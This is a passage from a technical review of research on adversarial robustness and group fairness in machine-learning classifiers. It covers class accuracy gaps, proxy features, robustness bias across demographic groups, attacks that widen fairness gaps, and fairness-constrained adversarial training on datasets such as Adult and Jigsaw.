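Xu and colleagues considered whether the larger gaps might simply reflect lower average accuracy. To separate the two effects, they analysed two normally distributed classes, one more scattered than the other. They proved that, compared with the best ordinary linear classifier, the best robust one makes fewer errors on the tight class and more on the scattered one. Tran and colleagues' two-group model has the same structure. In the previous section's worked case, switching from the natural threshold to the robust one widened the gap between the groups' error rates by 1.5 points but barely changed the average, so a gap can widen without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

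This explanation only partly fits the CIFAR-10 results. In the model, the easier class gains accuracy, but the network's error rate on cars more than tripled. Something else must have made the network less accurate on every class.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, describe how training for robustness could lower accuracy without creating a gap between classes. In one of their examples, the classifier has 52 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. Four strong features average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 48 weak ones average +0.5 and −0.5. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.75 can reverse the signs of the weak features' averages, so the best robust classifier ignores those features. If the classes are equally common, the error rate on unaltered data rises from 0.003% to 2.3%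 in both.

Suppose one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. The attacker can shrink the averages of the strong features from 1 to 0.25, which leaves so little evidence that the robust classifier relies heavily on which class is more common. It misclassifies half of the rare class and almost none of the common one, even without an attack. The ordinary classifier's error rate is below 0.1% for both classes. Hu and colleagues prove that with normally distributed data of equal spread, any imbalance between the classes makes the best robust classifier's accuracy gap larger than the ordinary classifier's. They find that imbalance affects the gap differently with heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are common.

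Training for robustness can make a decision system look fairer by some measures. If most applicants would default, a robust model may refuse nearly everyone, which reduces the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps because few people in any group are approved.

### Features that resist attack but follow the group

Robust training may also make a model rely more on proxies. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes core features, which determine the correct answer, from spurious features, which only correlate with it. Spurious features can help a robust model because an attacker must then spread a limited budget over more inputs.

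Suppose a lender needs to know an applicant's income, and in the training data income always equals neighbourhood wealth. A linear score can put a weight of 1 on income, or 0.5 on each field, and rank the training applicants identically. An attacker who can move the whole record by a Euclidean distance of ε can shift the income-only score by up to ε, but the mixed score by only 0.71ε, so adversarial training favours the mixed score. That score will underrate an applicant with a good income in a poor neighbourhood, and if neighbourhoods are ethnically segregated, it gains its extra robustness by using a proxy for ethnicity.

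The outcome depends on how attack size is measured. If the attacker can move each field by ε separately, the mixed score also shifts by ε (half from each field), so spreading the weight adds no robustness. Spreading the weight helps only if the proxy varies on a larger scale than the core feature. If neighbourhood wealth were recorded in units that made it three times as large as income, a weight of one third on it would give the same scores, and the attacker could shift them by only ε/3. Moayeri and colleagues found both patterns in a linear regression with two core and three spurious features.

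Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image networks, half trained with a Euclidean limit on changes to the image and half with a limit on the change to each pixel value. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the bird. They froze each network and trained only a new final layer, so the experiment tests the representation that a robust encoder passes to a later classifier. When the background did not match, all ten networks trained with the Euclidean limit lost more accuracy than an ordinary network, as did six of the ten trained with the pixel limit.

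Other tests supported this explanation. The robust networks lost about the same share of their accuracy as standard ones on ordinary corruptions such as blur, which affect the object and the background alike, but a larger share on photographs of household objects in unusual settings. A general loss of quality would not easily explain this difference.

Waterbirds is closer to the lending case than a comparison of cats and ships is, because the background is separate from the label, although backgrounds are not protected groups. The problem could be worse in tables of personal data, since researchers often do not let the attacker change categorical fields. In the census experiments by Rivas and Frank, the attack could change only six numeric fields. It could not change relationship status, which includes the values "husband" and "wife", so robust training could have made the model rely on that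 field more. They did not measure whether it did, but the demographic parity gap on unperturbed records hardly changed.

### Measurements on protected groups

Even without robust training, some groups are easier to attack than others. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. For each distance τ, they calculate the share of a group that the model classifies correctly and that lies more than τ from the decision boundary, and they compare the curves between groups. Across several network designs that predicted age from UTKFace photographs, faces labelled as Black were generally closer to the boundary than others, and faces labelled as Asian were generally further away. On Adience, another face dataset, a simple linear model showed only a minor difference for women.

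Because the curves count only correct predictions, they mix accuracy with distance. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of one group and 80% of another, and everyone it classifies correctly is equally far from the boundary. The area under the second group's curve is 11% smaller, even though the correctly classified members of both groups are equally hard to attack. The distances are also only estimates for models more complex than linear ones. On linear models, where Nanda and colleagues could compute the distances exactly, estimates from attacks matched the exact calculation on which side was more robust in 125 of 151 comparisons, and estimates from randomised smoothing did so in 101.

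A reusable encoder may bring unequal robustness from its original training data into a new task. Nanda and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, already showed robustness bias after a single pass through the face data, and some of it persisted after further training. A network trained from scratch showed almost none after one pass, when its predictions were still close to random. But Nanda and colleagues audited networks trained in the ordinary way, so their results do not show whether adversarial training would widen or narrow the differences.

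There is less evidence on that question, and it is mixed. According to Rivas and Frank, an earlier study by Sooksatra and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a model less fair on Adult, the census dataset. That study used a measure based on equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

Minch, Vu and Warren (2024), in *Fast & Fair*, found mixed results on the same dataset. They trained linear classifiers against worst-case perturbations and measured group gaps in positive predictions, error rates, and how often a given prediction was correct. Robust training narrowed three of the six gaps. On law school data, where the model predicted who would pass the bar exam from test scores and grades, robust training left the gaps between white and non-white students almost unchanged and made the model less accurate.

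The clearest improvement came on artificial hiring data. Minch and colleagues started with fair data, then raised the two test scores of everyone in group B and lowered those of everyone in group A. With perturbations of up to 0.18, robust training reduced every gap they measured in the training data, while accuracy on the test data fell from about 78% to 73%. The gaps shrank because the model applied a stricter standard to everyone. It hired far fewer unqualified members of group B, but it also rejected more of the qualified ones, and members of group A were no better off. With a slightly larger perturbation limit and longer training, the model hired nobody. Random perturbations of the same size had little effect on the gaps, so the changes came from training against worst-case perturbations, not from noise in general.

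Cresswell's 2025 review nevertheless lists wider gaps among the side effects of adversarial training, citing differences between classes as evidence. One of the causes he gives, bias from pre-training, matches what Nanda and colleagues observed in networks without adversarial training. The review deliberately covers only harmful interactions, though he acknowledges that helpful ones exist. It is a useful catalogue of risks, but it cannot show how often robust training harms protected groups.

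### Replacing words

The most favourable results come from text, where the designer chooses which words a model must treat as interchangeable. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used two methods designed to stop synonyms from changing a prediction. They applied interval bound propagation (IBP) to a small convolutional network (CNN) and SAFER to BERT, a pre-trained language model. IBP calculates an upper limit on the model's loss over all permitted substitutions and trains the model to lower that limit. SAFER replaces words at random during training.

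They used two datasets. For Jigsaw, the model identifies toxic comments, and the groups are comments that mention particular genders or sexual orientations. For Bias in Bios, it predicts a person's occupation from a short biography, and the groups are men and women. The measure of unfairness adds up how far each group's rate is from the overall rate:

gap = Σ over groups | rate for the group − overall rate |

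For biographies, the rate is the true positive rate. For comments, the figure is the sum for true positives plus the sum for false positives. "Certified" is the share of test cases for which the model is provably correct under every permitted substitution. "+ gender" means these substitutions also include pairs such as "he" and "she".

| Dataset | Training | Performance | Gap | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
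| Jigsaw | CNN | 0.957 | 0.508 | 0.270 |
| Jigsaw | CNN, IBP | 0.913 | 0.184 | 0.934 |
| Jigsaw | CNN, IBP + gender | 0.947 | 0.237 | 0.912 |
| Jigsaw | BERT | 0.914 | 0.553 | 0.950 |
| Jigsaw | BERT, SAFER | 0.918 | 0.286 | 0.967 |
| Jigsaw | BERT, SAFER + gender | 0.968 | 0.347 | 0.917 |
| Bias in Bios | CNN | 0.787 | 0.131 | 0.115 |
| Bias in Bios | CNN, IBP | 0.743 | 0.127 | 0.702 |
| Bias in Bios | CNN, IBP + gender | 0.749 | 0.104 | 0.711 |
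| Bias in Bios | BERT | 0.796 | 0.148 | 0.164 |
| Bias in Bios | BERT, SAFER | 0.744 | 0.134 | 0.726 |
| Bias in Bios | BERT, SAFER + gender | 0.761 | 0.097 | 0.733 |

(Performance is AUROC for Jigsaw, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy for Bias in Bios.)

On the biographies, training for robustness to word substitutions reduced the gender gap much more when the substitutions included gender pairs. The original list of substitutes for "girl" includes "girls" and "women" but not "boy", so a model can be robust to every substitution on the list and still treat men and women differently. Training on this list made the models far more robust but reduced the gap by only 3% for the CNN and 9% for BERT. Adding the gender pairs increased the reductions to 21% and 34%, and accuracy was slightly higher than with the original list.

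The pattern reversed on Jigsaw, where the original list cut the gap by 64% for the CNN and 48% for BERT, and adding gender pairs widened it again. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the pairs cover only men and women, while the measure also includes non-binary people and sexual orientation. That could explain why the pairs helped less, but it doesn't as easily explain why they widened the gap.

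Another possibility is that the models trained on the original list flagged very few comments. Under IBP, the false positive part of the gap fell from 0.197 to 0.005, as one would expect if the model hardly ever flagged a harmless comment. Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out that a model that never identifies a toxic comment has no gap in true positives either. If most comments are harmless, such a model would also have a high certified accuracy. BERT's AUROC did not fall under SAFER, but AUROC measures how well a model ranks comments, not how many it flags. The published results do not include the share of comments each model flagged, which would help settle this.

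Pruksachatkun and colleagues also examined which words most influenced the predictions. On Jigsaw, gendered words appeared among the five most influential words 37 times for the ordinary CNN and 23 times for the IBP model. But they chose comments that the ordinary model had wrongly classified as toxic and the IBP model had classified correctly. One would expect the IBP model to rely less on misleading words in these comments, so the counts may exaggerate how much IBP reduces the influence of gendered words in general.

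The experiments also tested how fairness methods affect robustness, and the effect depended on the method and sometimes on the data. Training the CNN against an adversary that predicts the protected attribute raised its certified accuracy from 0.270 to 0.644 on Jigsaw and from 0.115 to 0.180 on Bias in Bios. However, it reduced the group gap by only 3% on Jigsaw and 13% on Bias in Bios. Reweighting training examples to reduce bias lowered certified accuracy on both datasets. Removing the gender direction from the word vectors raised certified accuracy to 0.404 on Jigsaw but lowered it to 0.070 on Bias in Bios.

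## The case that the two must be set separately

Adversarial training narrowed some group gaps in these experiments and widened others, which suggests that robustness and group fairness are separate properties. On this view, robust training limits how much a gap can change when someone perturbs the inputs, but it does not determine the gap's initial size. If a bank's model approves 80% of men and 40% of women, and still does so under attack, it is stable but has a parity gap of 0.4. The model needs one constraint on the size of the gap and another on its stability.

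Conversely, Chai, Jang and colleagues warn in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) that a model that seems fair can treat groups very differently after changes too small to notice. In an earlier version of the work, *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (2023), Chai and Wang reported an example from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The true positive rates for young and older people differed by 0.03, but a perturbation of size 0.1 raised the difference to 0.86.

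### Attacks on fairness

An ordinary adversarial attack tries to make predictions wrong. An attack on fairness tries to make them unequal, by changing people's inputs within a size limit so as to maximise

| mean f(x) for group 1 − mean f(x) for group 0 |

where f(x) is the probability of approval that the model gives to person x. Each person affects only their own group's average, so the attacker can treat everyone separately. The attack raises the score of everyone in the group with the higher average and lowers the score of everyone in the other group, whereas an attack on accuracy goes by the true outcome. If a bank gives men higher scores on average, the two attacks act as follows.

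| Applicant | Attack on fairness | Attack on accuracy | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who would repay | raises score | lowers score | no |
| Man who would default | raises score | raises score | yes |
| Woman who would repay | lowers score | lowers score | yes |
| Woman who would default | lowers score | raises score | no |

An attack on fairness can therefore correct mistakes. For example, if the bank had refused a man who would repay, the attack can get him the loan. If the attack succeeds completely, the bank approves every man and refuses every woman.

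If an attack on accuracy succeeds completely, the bank approves everyone who would default and refuses everyone who would repay, in both groups. Equalised odds then holds perfectly, and the parity gap equals the difference between the groups' repayment rates. A small fairness gap under attack is therefore reassuring only if the model is still accurate.

Chai and Wang prove a relation between attacks on different group measures that holds in only one direction, although Chai and colleagues describe such attacks as equivalent. A complete attack on parity approves everyone in one group and no one in the other, which also maximises the equalised odds gap. A complete attack on equalised odds might instead make every prediction right for women and wrong for men. Both groups would then include some approvals, so the parity gap would not reach its maximum.

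### How one kind of robustness limits the other

For example, if a score is linear and an attacker can move each field by ε, both attacks move every person's score by the same amount, ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and differ only in direction. Training that makes this movement small relative to people's distances from the threshold protects against both.

Chai and Wang extend the idea to nonlinear models by comparing similar people in different groups. Suppose the bank has approved a man and a woman who would both repay. An attack on accuracy lowers both scores, and they show that, approximately,

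fall in his score ≤ fall in her score + Σ √n · α · K · d

The sum runs over the steps of the attack, n is the number of input fields, α is the step size, and d is the distance between the two attacked records at each step. K is an upper limit on how quickly the model's gradient can change from one input to another. Since an attack on fairness also lowers the woman's score, training against such attacks limits the first term. This protects the man from attacks on accuracy if his record is close to hers.

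A second theorem shows how resistance to attacks on accuracy can limit the effect of attacks on fairness. It applies to a man and a woman the bank has refused, though both would repay. An attack on fairness raises the man's score, which may get him a loan and widen the gap. The theorem limits how much the changes in their losses can differ, and the limit is tighter when attacks on accuracy affect the woman less. A similar result covers people the bank has approved, though they would default.

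These bounds can be too loose to be useful. With 100 fields, ten steps of 0.01, K = 1 and records at a distance of 1, the extra term in the first bound is 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 1. A probability cannot fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is also weakest when few people in one group resemble people in the other, which is when large gaps are most likely. Lowering the bound does not prove that the actual change shrinks, and adversarial training may alter K. The theorems give a reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to improve together, but they don't ensure it.

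A simpler inequality in the same work is more useful for deciding what to constrain:

gap under attack ≤ gap without attack + average change in score for A = 0 + average change in score for A = 1

Suppose a model's average scores differ by 0.19 between men and women, and an attack can change scores by up to 0.03 on average in each group. The gap under attack is then at most 0.25. Robust training that reduces the changes to 0.005 lowers this limit to 0.20, but the original gap remains. A fairness penalty that removes the original gap but leaves the model as sensitive as before still allows a gap of up to 0.06 under attack.

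### Fair adversarial training

Chai and Wang accordingly combine the two requirements:

minimise the average loss on records perturbed to reduce accuracy, subject to L ≤ γ

L is a smooth measure of the gap between groups and γ is the largest value allowed. They impose the fairness condition in three alternative ways: by adjusting the training labels, by adding an equalised odds penalty to the loss, or by adjusting each group's decision threshold after training. (With separate thresholds, a flip of the recorded attribute can change someone's decision, so this version can reduce a group gap while violating flip invariance.)

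They tested small neural networks on Adult and Compas with race as the sensitive attribute, German credit with sex, and CelebA with age, where the task was to predict gender. Under attack, group gaps rose sharply in networks with ordinary training, even with a fairness method added. Adversarial training slowed the increase, and combining it with a fairness method gave the best results. On CelebA, a perturbation of 0.1 left a difference in true positive rates of 0.12 to 0.15 between young and older people, compared with 0.86 in the opening example.

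But the protection was uneven. The next table gives the demographic parity gap for the version that adjusts training labels. The "near training size" column gives the gap under the smallest test attack at least as large as the training perturbations, with the attack's size in brackets.

| Dataset | Size in training | Gap, no attack | Gap, near training size | Gap, attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
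| Adult | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.070 (0.2) | 0.088 |
| Compas | 0.005 | 0.070 | 0.154 (0.01) | 0.844 |
| German credit | 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.130 (0.05) | 0.670 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.160 (0.1) | 0.440 |

On CelebA, the gap tripled under an attack no larger than those in training. For Compas and German credit, Chai and Wang trained the networks with the largest perturbations that still let training converge, but the larger attacks went far beyond these. With an attack of 0.1 on Compas, the network predicted that no white defendants would reoffend, but it wrongly predicted that 44% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend would do so.

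The apparent success on Adult is limited, because the network identified only about 27% of high earners in either group before any attack. The small gaps may also reflect a weak attack as well as a robust network. The attack should have raised white people's scores, since they had the higher average, yet their true positive rate fell from 0.268 to 0.203 as the attack grew to 0.5.

Chai and Wang also tried the reverse, training a network against attacks on fairness. On Adult, this network was much more robust to attacks on accuracy than the ordinary network, which supports the claim that one kind of robustness carries over to the other. But their results for fairness methods without adversarial training are evidence that a smaller gap on unperturbed data does not make a model robust.

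### Setting a budget for the parity gap

Rivas and Frank make the size of the gap an explicit setting. Let q be the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities on attacked records. Their budget τ requires

q² ≤ τ

A budget of τ = 0.015 limits the difference in average probabilities to √0.015, or about 12.2 percentage points, but it does not limit the gap in decisions.

With g = q² − τ for the amount by which the model exceeds its budget, the training loss is

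adversarial loss + λ · g + (μ/2) · max(g, 0)²

Here λ, the multiplier, sets the price of exceeding the budget, and μ adds a penalty that grows faster for larger violations. Training starts with λ = 0 and μ = 1. After each pass through the data, the method attacks the whole training set again, measures g and updates

λ ← max(λ + g, 0)

It also doubles μ if the model is still over budget and the violation is more than a quarter of its previous size.

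Suppose τ = 0.015 and the first pass leaves a gap of 0.20. Then g = 0.20² − 0.015 = 0.025, so λ rises to 0.025. If the next pass reduces the gap to 0.15, g is 0.0075 and λ rises to 0.0325. Because g is more than a quarter of its previous value, μ doubles to 2. If the gap then falls to 0.10, g is −0.005, λ falls to 0.0275 and μ stays the same. The designer thus chooses the permitted gap and lets training find the weight needed to reach it, instead of guessing the weight in advance.

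Rivas and Frank used 45,222 records from the Adult dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regression and a network with 64 hidden units, each with three random seeds that also changed how the data was split. They withheld the sex field from the models and used it only to compute the penalty and measure the gaps. All 30 models with a budget met it on validation data at some point during training.

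### What robust training changed

The table shows averages over the three seeds. Each pair of values gives the result without an attack, then with an attack at ε = 0.3. The opportunity gap is the true positive rate for men minus that for women, so a negative value means the model identifies a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) | Opportunity gap (points) |
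|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 76.45 / 64.12 | 18.95 / 23.85 | 12.21 / 13.98 |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial | 74.02 / 71.88 | 18.48 / 19.18 | 17.32 / 16.06 |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 69.14 / 67.30 | 9.13 / 9.17 | −2.97 / −2.74 |
| Small network | Ordinary | 78.27 / 62.75 | 18.64 / 24.22 | 7.99 / 6.42 |
| Small network | Adversarial | 77.53 / 74.20 | 18.30 / 18.89 | 8.74 / 9.87 |
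| Small network | Adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 74.32 / 71.09 | 10.04 / 9.59 | −8.70 / −9.79 |

Under attack, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy by 7.77 points for logistic regression and 11.45 for the network. It also prevented 85.7% and 89.5%, respectively, of the increase in the parity gap caused by the attack. But on unperturbed records, the gap fell only from 18.95 to 18.48 points for logistic regression and from 18.64 to 18.30 for the network. This is the clearest evidence that making a model robust can keep an attack from widening the gap without reducing the gap that already exists.

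The attack was designed only to reduce accuracy, but it also widened the parity gap of the ordinary models. Most people in the data are low earners, so an attack that causes errors mostly creates false predictions of high income. More men than women were close enough to the threshold for the attack to push them over it. For ordinary logistic regression, the attack overturned 18.9% of correct predictions for men and 6.3% for women. The share of men predicted to be high earners rose by 7.5 percentage points, and the share of women by 2.6. An attack designed to reduce fairness might have widened the gap further, but Rivas and Frank did not test one.

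Robust training affected equal opportunity more than it affected parity. For logistic regression on unperturbed records, it widened the opportunity gap from 12.21 to 17.32 points, because the true positive rate fell by about 9 points for women and 4 for men. The gap varies by more than 4 points between seeds, so its exact size is uncertain. But the increase means that an unchanged parity gap is not enough to conclude that robust training leaves other kinds of fairness unchanged. The wider gaps between classes in image experiments are another reason to avoid that conclusion.

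The parity gap also cannot stay the same at every strength of robust training, because sufficiently strict training would produce a constant model, which has no gap. Rivas and Frank used training perturbations that were too small to reach that extreme.

### The cost of a smaller gap

With τ = 0.015, the parity gap under attack was 52.2% smaller for logistic regression and 49.2% smaller for the network than with adversarial training alone. Balanced accuracy fell by 4.59 and 3.11 points, but the models were still more accurate under attack than the ordinary ones, by 3.18 and 8.34 points. Tran and colleagues likewise found, in their joint training run, that a penalty for accuracy parity did not stop adversarial training from improving robustness.

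Rivas and Frank tested five budgets to see how much accuracy is lost as the budget tightens. For logistic regression under attack, tightening τ from 0.025 to 0.005 reduced the parity gap from 15.37 points to 0.25 and balanced accuracy from 70.67% to 58.98%. Ordinary training reached 64.12%, so the strictest budget removed more accuracy than robust training had added. The network did better on balanced accuracy at the strictest setting, with 66.95%, though its gap was larger, at 2.91 points.

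These losses overstate how much information about income the models lost. At τ = 0.015, AUROC under attack fell only from 0.857 to 0.854 for logistic regression and from 0.870 to 0.865 for the network. The models still ranked people almost as well as before, but fewer high earners reached the fixed threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold might recover some balanced accuracy, although it could also widen the parity gap again.

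Most of the improvement in parity came from levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. Logistic regression reduced the share of men it predicted to be high earners by 8.39 percentage points and raised the share of women by only 0.95. It identified about 418 of every 1,000 high-earning men, down from 576, and about 448 of every 1,000 high-earning women, up from 402. The network's predicted share likewise fell by 6.44 points for men and rose by 1.82 for women.

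### Why the opportunity gap reversed

At τ = 0.015, both models identified high-earning women more often than high-earning men on average, the reverse of the original difference. Rivas and Frank prove an identity that helps to explain this. Let π be the share of a group that truly belongs to the positive class, TPR the share of those people who get a positive prediction, and FPR the share of everyone else who gets one. With 0 for men and 1 for women,

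parity gap = π₀ · (TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − π₀) · (FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (π₀ − π₁) · (TPR₁ − FPR₁)

The first term comes from the opportunity gap and the second from unequal false positive rates. The third comes from the difference in base rates, which is large here. The published rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the test data were high earners. For logistic regression on unperturbed records, the three terms have roughly these values in percentage points:

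| Source of the parity gap | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal true positive rates | 5.4 | −0.9 |
| Unequal false positive rates | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Unequal base rates | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Total | 18.5 | 9.1 |

(The first column's terms do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The budget nearly eliminated the first two terms together, but the third grew. The third term shrinks only if the model becomes worse at telling high-earning women from other women. For the parity gap to reach zero without that loss, the first two terms would have to add up to about −8.4, so the model would have to favour women among high earners, low earners or both. If the false positive rates were equal, the true positive rate would have to be about 27 points higher for women than for men.

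Rivas and Frank also derive an exact condition for the reversal. If the original opportunity gap is e, and the true positive rates change by Δ₀ for men and Δ₁ for women, then

the new opportunity gap is negative if and only if Δ₁ − Δ₀ > e

For logistic regression, e was 17.32. The true positive rate rose by 4.54 points for women and fell by 15.75 for men, a relative change of about 20.3. This exceeds e, so the gap became −2.97. For the network, e was 8.74 and the relative change was 17.43, so the gap became −8.70. The important finding is how far the rates moved. Rivas and Frank report that their measurements satisfy the theorem, but any set of true positive rates must satisfy it, so this only checks the arithmetic.

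The average opportunity gap changed sign between the loosest and strictest budgets for both models at all four attack strengths, including no attack. The point where it changed sign varied, and at τ = 0.015 and ε = 0.3 the gap was still positive for one of the three logistic regression models. Of the 24 individual sequences of models, 18 crossed zero. At the strictest budget, the average gap was −19.87 points for logistic regression and −22.50 for the network under attack. A designer who wanted equal opportunity on these data would probably choose a looser budget and accept a parity gap of roughly 10 to 15 points.

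### The missing comparison

To find out whether robustness changes how much performance a model loses when parity is enforced, one needs to compare ordinary and adversarially trained models, each with and without a fairness constraint. Rivas and Frank trained three of these four kinds of model. They did not train a model with a fairness constraint but without adversarial training, and they name this as an important control to add.

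On unperturbed records, the budget lowered the balanced accuracy of adversarially trained logistic regression by 4.88 points. If the same budget lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 2 points, robust training would have increased the accuracy lost to parity, whereas a drop of 8 points would mean robust training had reduced it. An equal drop in both models would suggest that the two requirements are largely independent. The published results fit all three possibilities. They also cover one dataset and one sensitive attribute, and do not compare the adjustable budget with a penalty of fixed weight.

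Chai and Wang did train all four kinds of model, so they could show that fairness methods alone did not protect the gap from attack. Their work supports using two constraints, and Chai and colleagues describe the changes needed to existing robust training as minor. But Chai and Wang did not compare the models at the same level of fairness, so how much harder each constraint makes it to satisfy the other remains unmeasured.

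### What an encoder would need

All of these experiments trained complete classifiers, but an encoder's owner doesn't know which classifiers other people will attach to it, which makes attacks harder to anticipate. In another experiment, Rivas and Frank attacked an ordinary model and trained new models on the resulting fixed set of perturbed records. When they attacked the new models directly with ε = 0.3, balanced accuracy fell to 29.6% for logistic regression and 4.5% for the network. An encoder trained only against attacks on its owner's classifier might fail in the same way once a vendor attaches a different one.

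The robustness part of the objective would therefore have to limit how far the vector can move in any direction, as LCIFR's training loss does, not just in directions that affect one classifier. It would also have to fix the scale of the vectors or measure movement relative to their spread, so that rescaling them would not count as stability.

Fairness would require a limit on how well the best possible adversary could tell the groups apart from the encoder's output, not just a limit on one classifier's average probabilities, because the adversary's success caps the parity gap of every classifier. The limit would have to apply to perturbed vectors as well. Suppose an encoder gives each person a single number, with the same normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 for men and women. No classifier that uses only this number has a parity gap. If an attacker can raise every man's number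 by 0.1 and lower every woman's by 0.1, a classifier with a threshold at the original mean has a gap of about 8 points. If the attacker can move the numbers by only 0.01, the largest possible gap is about 0.8 points. Group independence ensures a zero gap only when there is no attack, so the gap an attack can create depends on the encoder's stability.

In *Adversarial Latent Feature Augmentation for Fairness*, Jung, Chai and Wang (2025) look for regions of an encoder's vector space where the classifier makes disproportionately many mistakes about some groups. They then perturb vectors towards those regions and retrain only the last layer. This can make that classifier fairer, but the encoder does not change, so the improvement does not carry over to a classifier that another vendor trains on the original vectors.

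Equal opportunity would still need a separate check for each use. An encoder's owner can estimate how well sex can be predicted from the vectors without knowing what a vendor will predict, but true positive rates depend on the vendor's labels. One vendor might predict income and another loan repayment, with different base rates in each group. Under the same limit on the encoder, the first vendor's model could then have a higher true positive rate for women, and the second vendor's a higher rate for men.

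## First point of dispute: what "fair" is taken to mean

Agarwal and colleagues found that fairness and stability improve together, while Tran and colleagues found that fairness makes a model easier to attack. These results do not contradict each other, because "fair" means flip invariance in the first paper and accuracy parity in the second. Comparing such claims requires working out how much fairness a stable encoder provides under each definition separately.

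### How far smoothness limits a gap between groups

Stability concerns changes to one person's record, whereas group criteria compare different people, so the link between them depends on how far apart the groups' records are. A suitable measure is the earth mover's distance. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, explain it as the least work needed to reshape a mound of sand from the shape of group 0's distribution into that of group 1's. For groups of equal size, it can be found by pairing each member of one group with a member of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If the incomes are 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 2, 3 and 6 in the other, pairing them in order gives distances of 1, 1 and 3, which average about 1.67.

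Suppose an encoder with Lipschitz constant L produces a single number z. For any pairing of x in group 0 with x′ in group 1,

|mean of z in group 0 − mean of z in group 1| ≤ average of |z(x) − z(x′)| ≤ L · average of ‖x − x′‖

This holds for every pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance. If W is the earth mover's distance between the groups' inputs, then

difference in group means ≤ L · W

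Dwork and colleagues proved this for classifiers that give each person a probability of a good outcome, with L = 1. The difference in average probability between the groups is then the demographic parity gap. They also proved that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some classifier that satisfies the smoothness condition has a gap of exactly W. Smoothness therefore guarantees parity only when the groups already look alike.

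In their example, a bank chooses which of two loan advertisements to show each person. A protected group makes up 10% of the population, and credit scores split everyone into a low cluster and a high cluster. The low cluster contains 90% of the protected group but only 10% of everyone else. If the bank shows the better offer only to the high cluster, 10% of the protected group and 90% of everyone else see it, a parity gap of 0.8. This policy is smooth because it treats everyone within a cluster the same and the clusters are far apart. To close the gap while still treating each cluster uniformly, the bank would have to give both clusters the same chance of seeing the better offer, which means ignoring credit scores.

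A smaller Lipschitz constant lowers the limit on the difference in means, but a tiny difference can still identify the group. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, income and 0.001 · s, where s is the sensitive attribute. Flipping s moves the vector by only 0.001, far below NIFTY's flip bound, yet the second number still identifies each person's group. A vendor could use that number to approve one group and refuse the other.

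### One income and three encoders

A small example shows how the definitions differ. Each record contains an income x and a sensitive attribute s. Income is normally distributed with mean 0 in group 0 and mean 1 in group 1, and standard deviation 1 in both. The groups are equally large. The earth mover's distance between their incomes is 1, because the best pairing matches each person in group 0 with someone in group 1 whose income is 1 higher.

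The encoder z = x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a flip doesn't change its output. But the group means differ by 1, the most the bound allows.

The encoder z = x − s removes this difference and is group-independent, because its output has the same distribution in both groups. However, flipping s now changes z by 1, so two people with the same income get different outputs if they belong to different groups.

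The encoder z = |x − 0.5| measures how far an income is from the midpoint between the group means. It is smooth and does not use s. It is also group-independent, because the two income distributions are mirror images around 0.5. But it maps incomes of 2 and −1 to the same value, z = 1.5.

To measure the lost information, suppose that applicants would repay if and only if their incomes are above 0.5. Those applicants make up 31% of group 0 and 69% of group 1. The last two columns describe a bank that sees only z and uses the best possible threshold.

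| Encoder | Effect of a flip | Difference in group means | Parity gap | Sum of the groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (x) | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Income minus attribute (x − s) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Distance of income from 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Smoothness, flip invariance and group independence are therefore logically compatible, but a representation with all three loses information. With z = |x − 0.5|, the bank does no better than it would by approving everyone.

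A bank that reads income directly can do somewhat better while ignoring s and approving equal shares of both groups, but only with a strange rule. The rule that does this with the fewest errors approves applicants with incomes between 0.5 and about 1.73 or below about −0.73, and its error rates add up to 0.55. It equalizes the approval rates by refusing the richest applicants, who mostly belong to group 1, and approving the poorest, who mostly belong to group 0.

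How much predictive accuracy a fair encoder loses depends on the data. If repayment depended only on payment history, and payment history had the same distribution in both groups, the encoder could pass on payment history alone and lose no accuracy.

### Equal incomes or equal ranks

The encoder z = x − s gives the same output to people with the same rank in their own groups. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) proves that this approach, which moves each group's predictions onto a common distribution and keeps everyone's order within the group, gives the lowest squared error of any that satisfies parity. In the example, the best prediction of income under parity is x − s + 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. The best prediction from |x − 0.5| alone is 0.5 for everyone, with an average squared error of 1.25.

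Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, show that this best parity predictor conflicts with a strict form of individual fairness, which lets two people's final predictions differ by at most K times the difference between their original predictions, whatever their groups. People with the same original prediction must therefore get the same final one. Unless the original predictions already satisfied parity, the best parity predictor shifts the groups by different amounts and so breaks this rule. Any predictor that closes part of the gap between the groups with the least possible loss of accuracy also breaks it.

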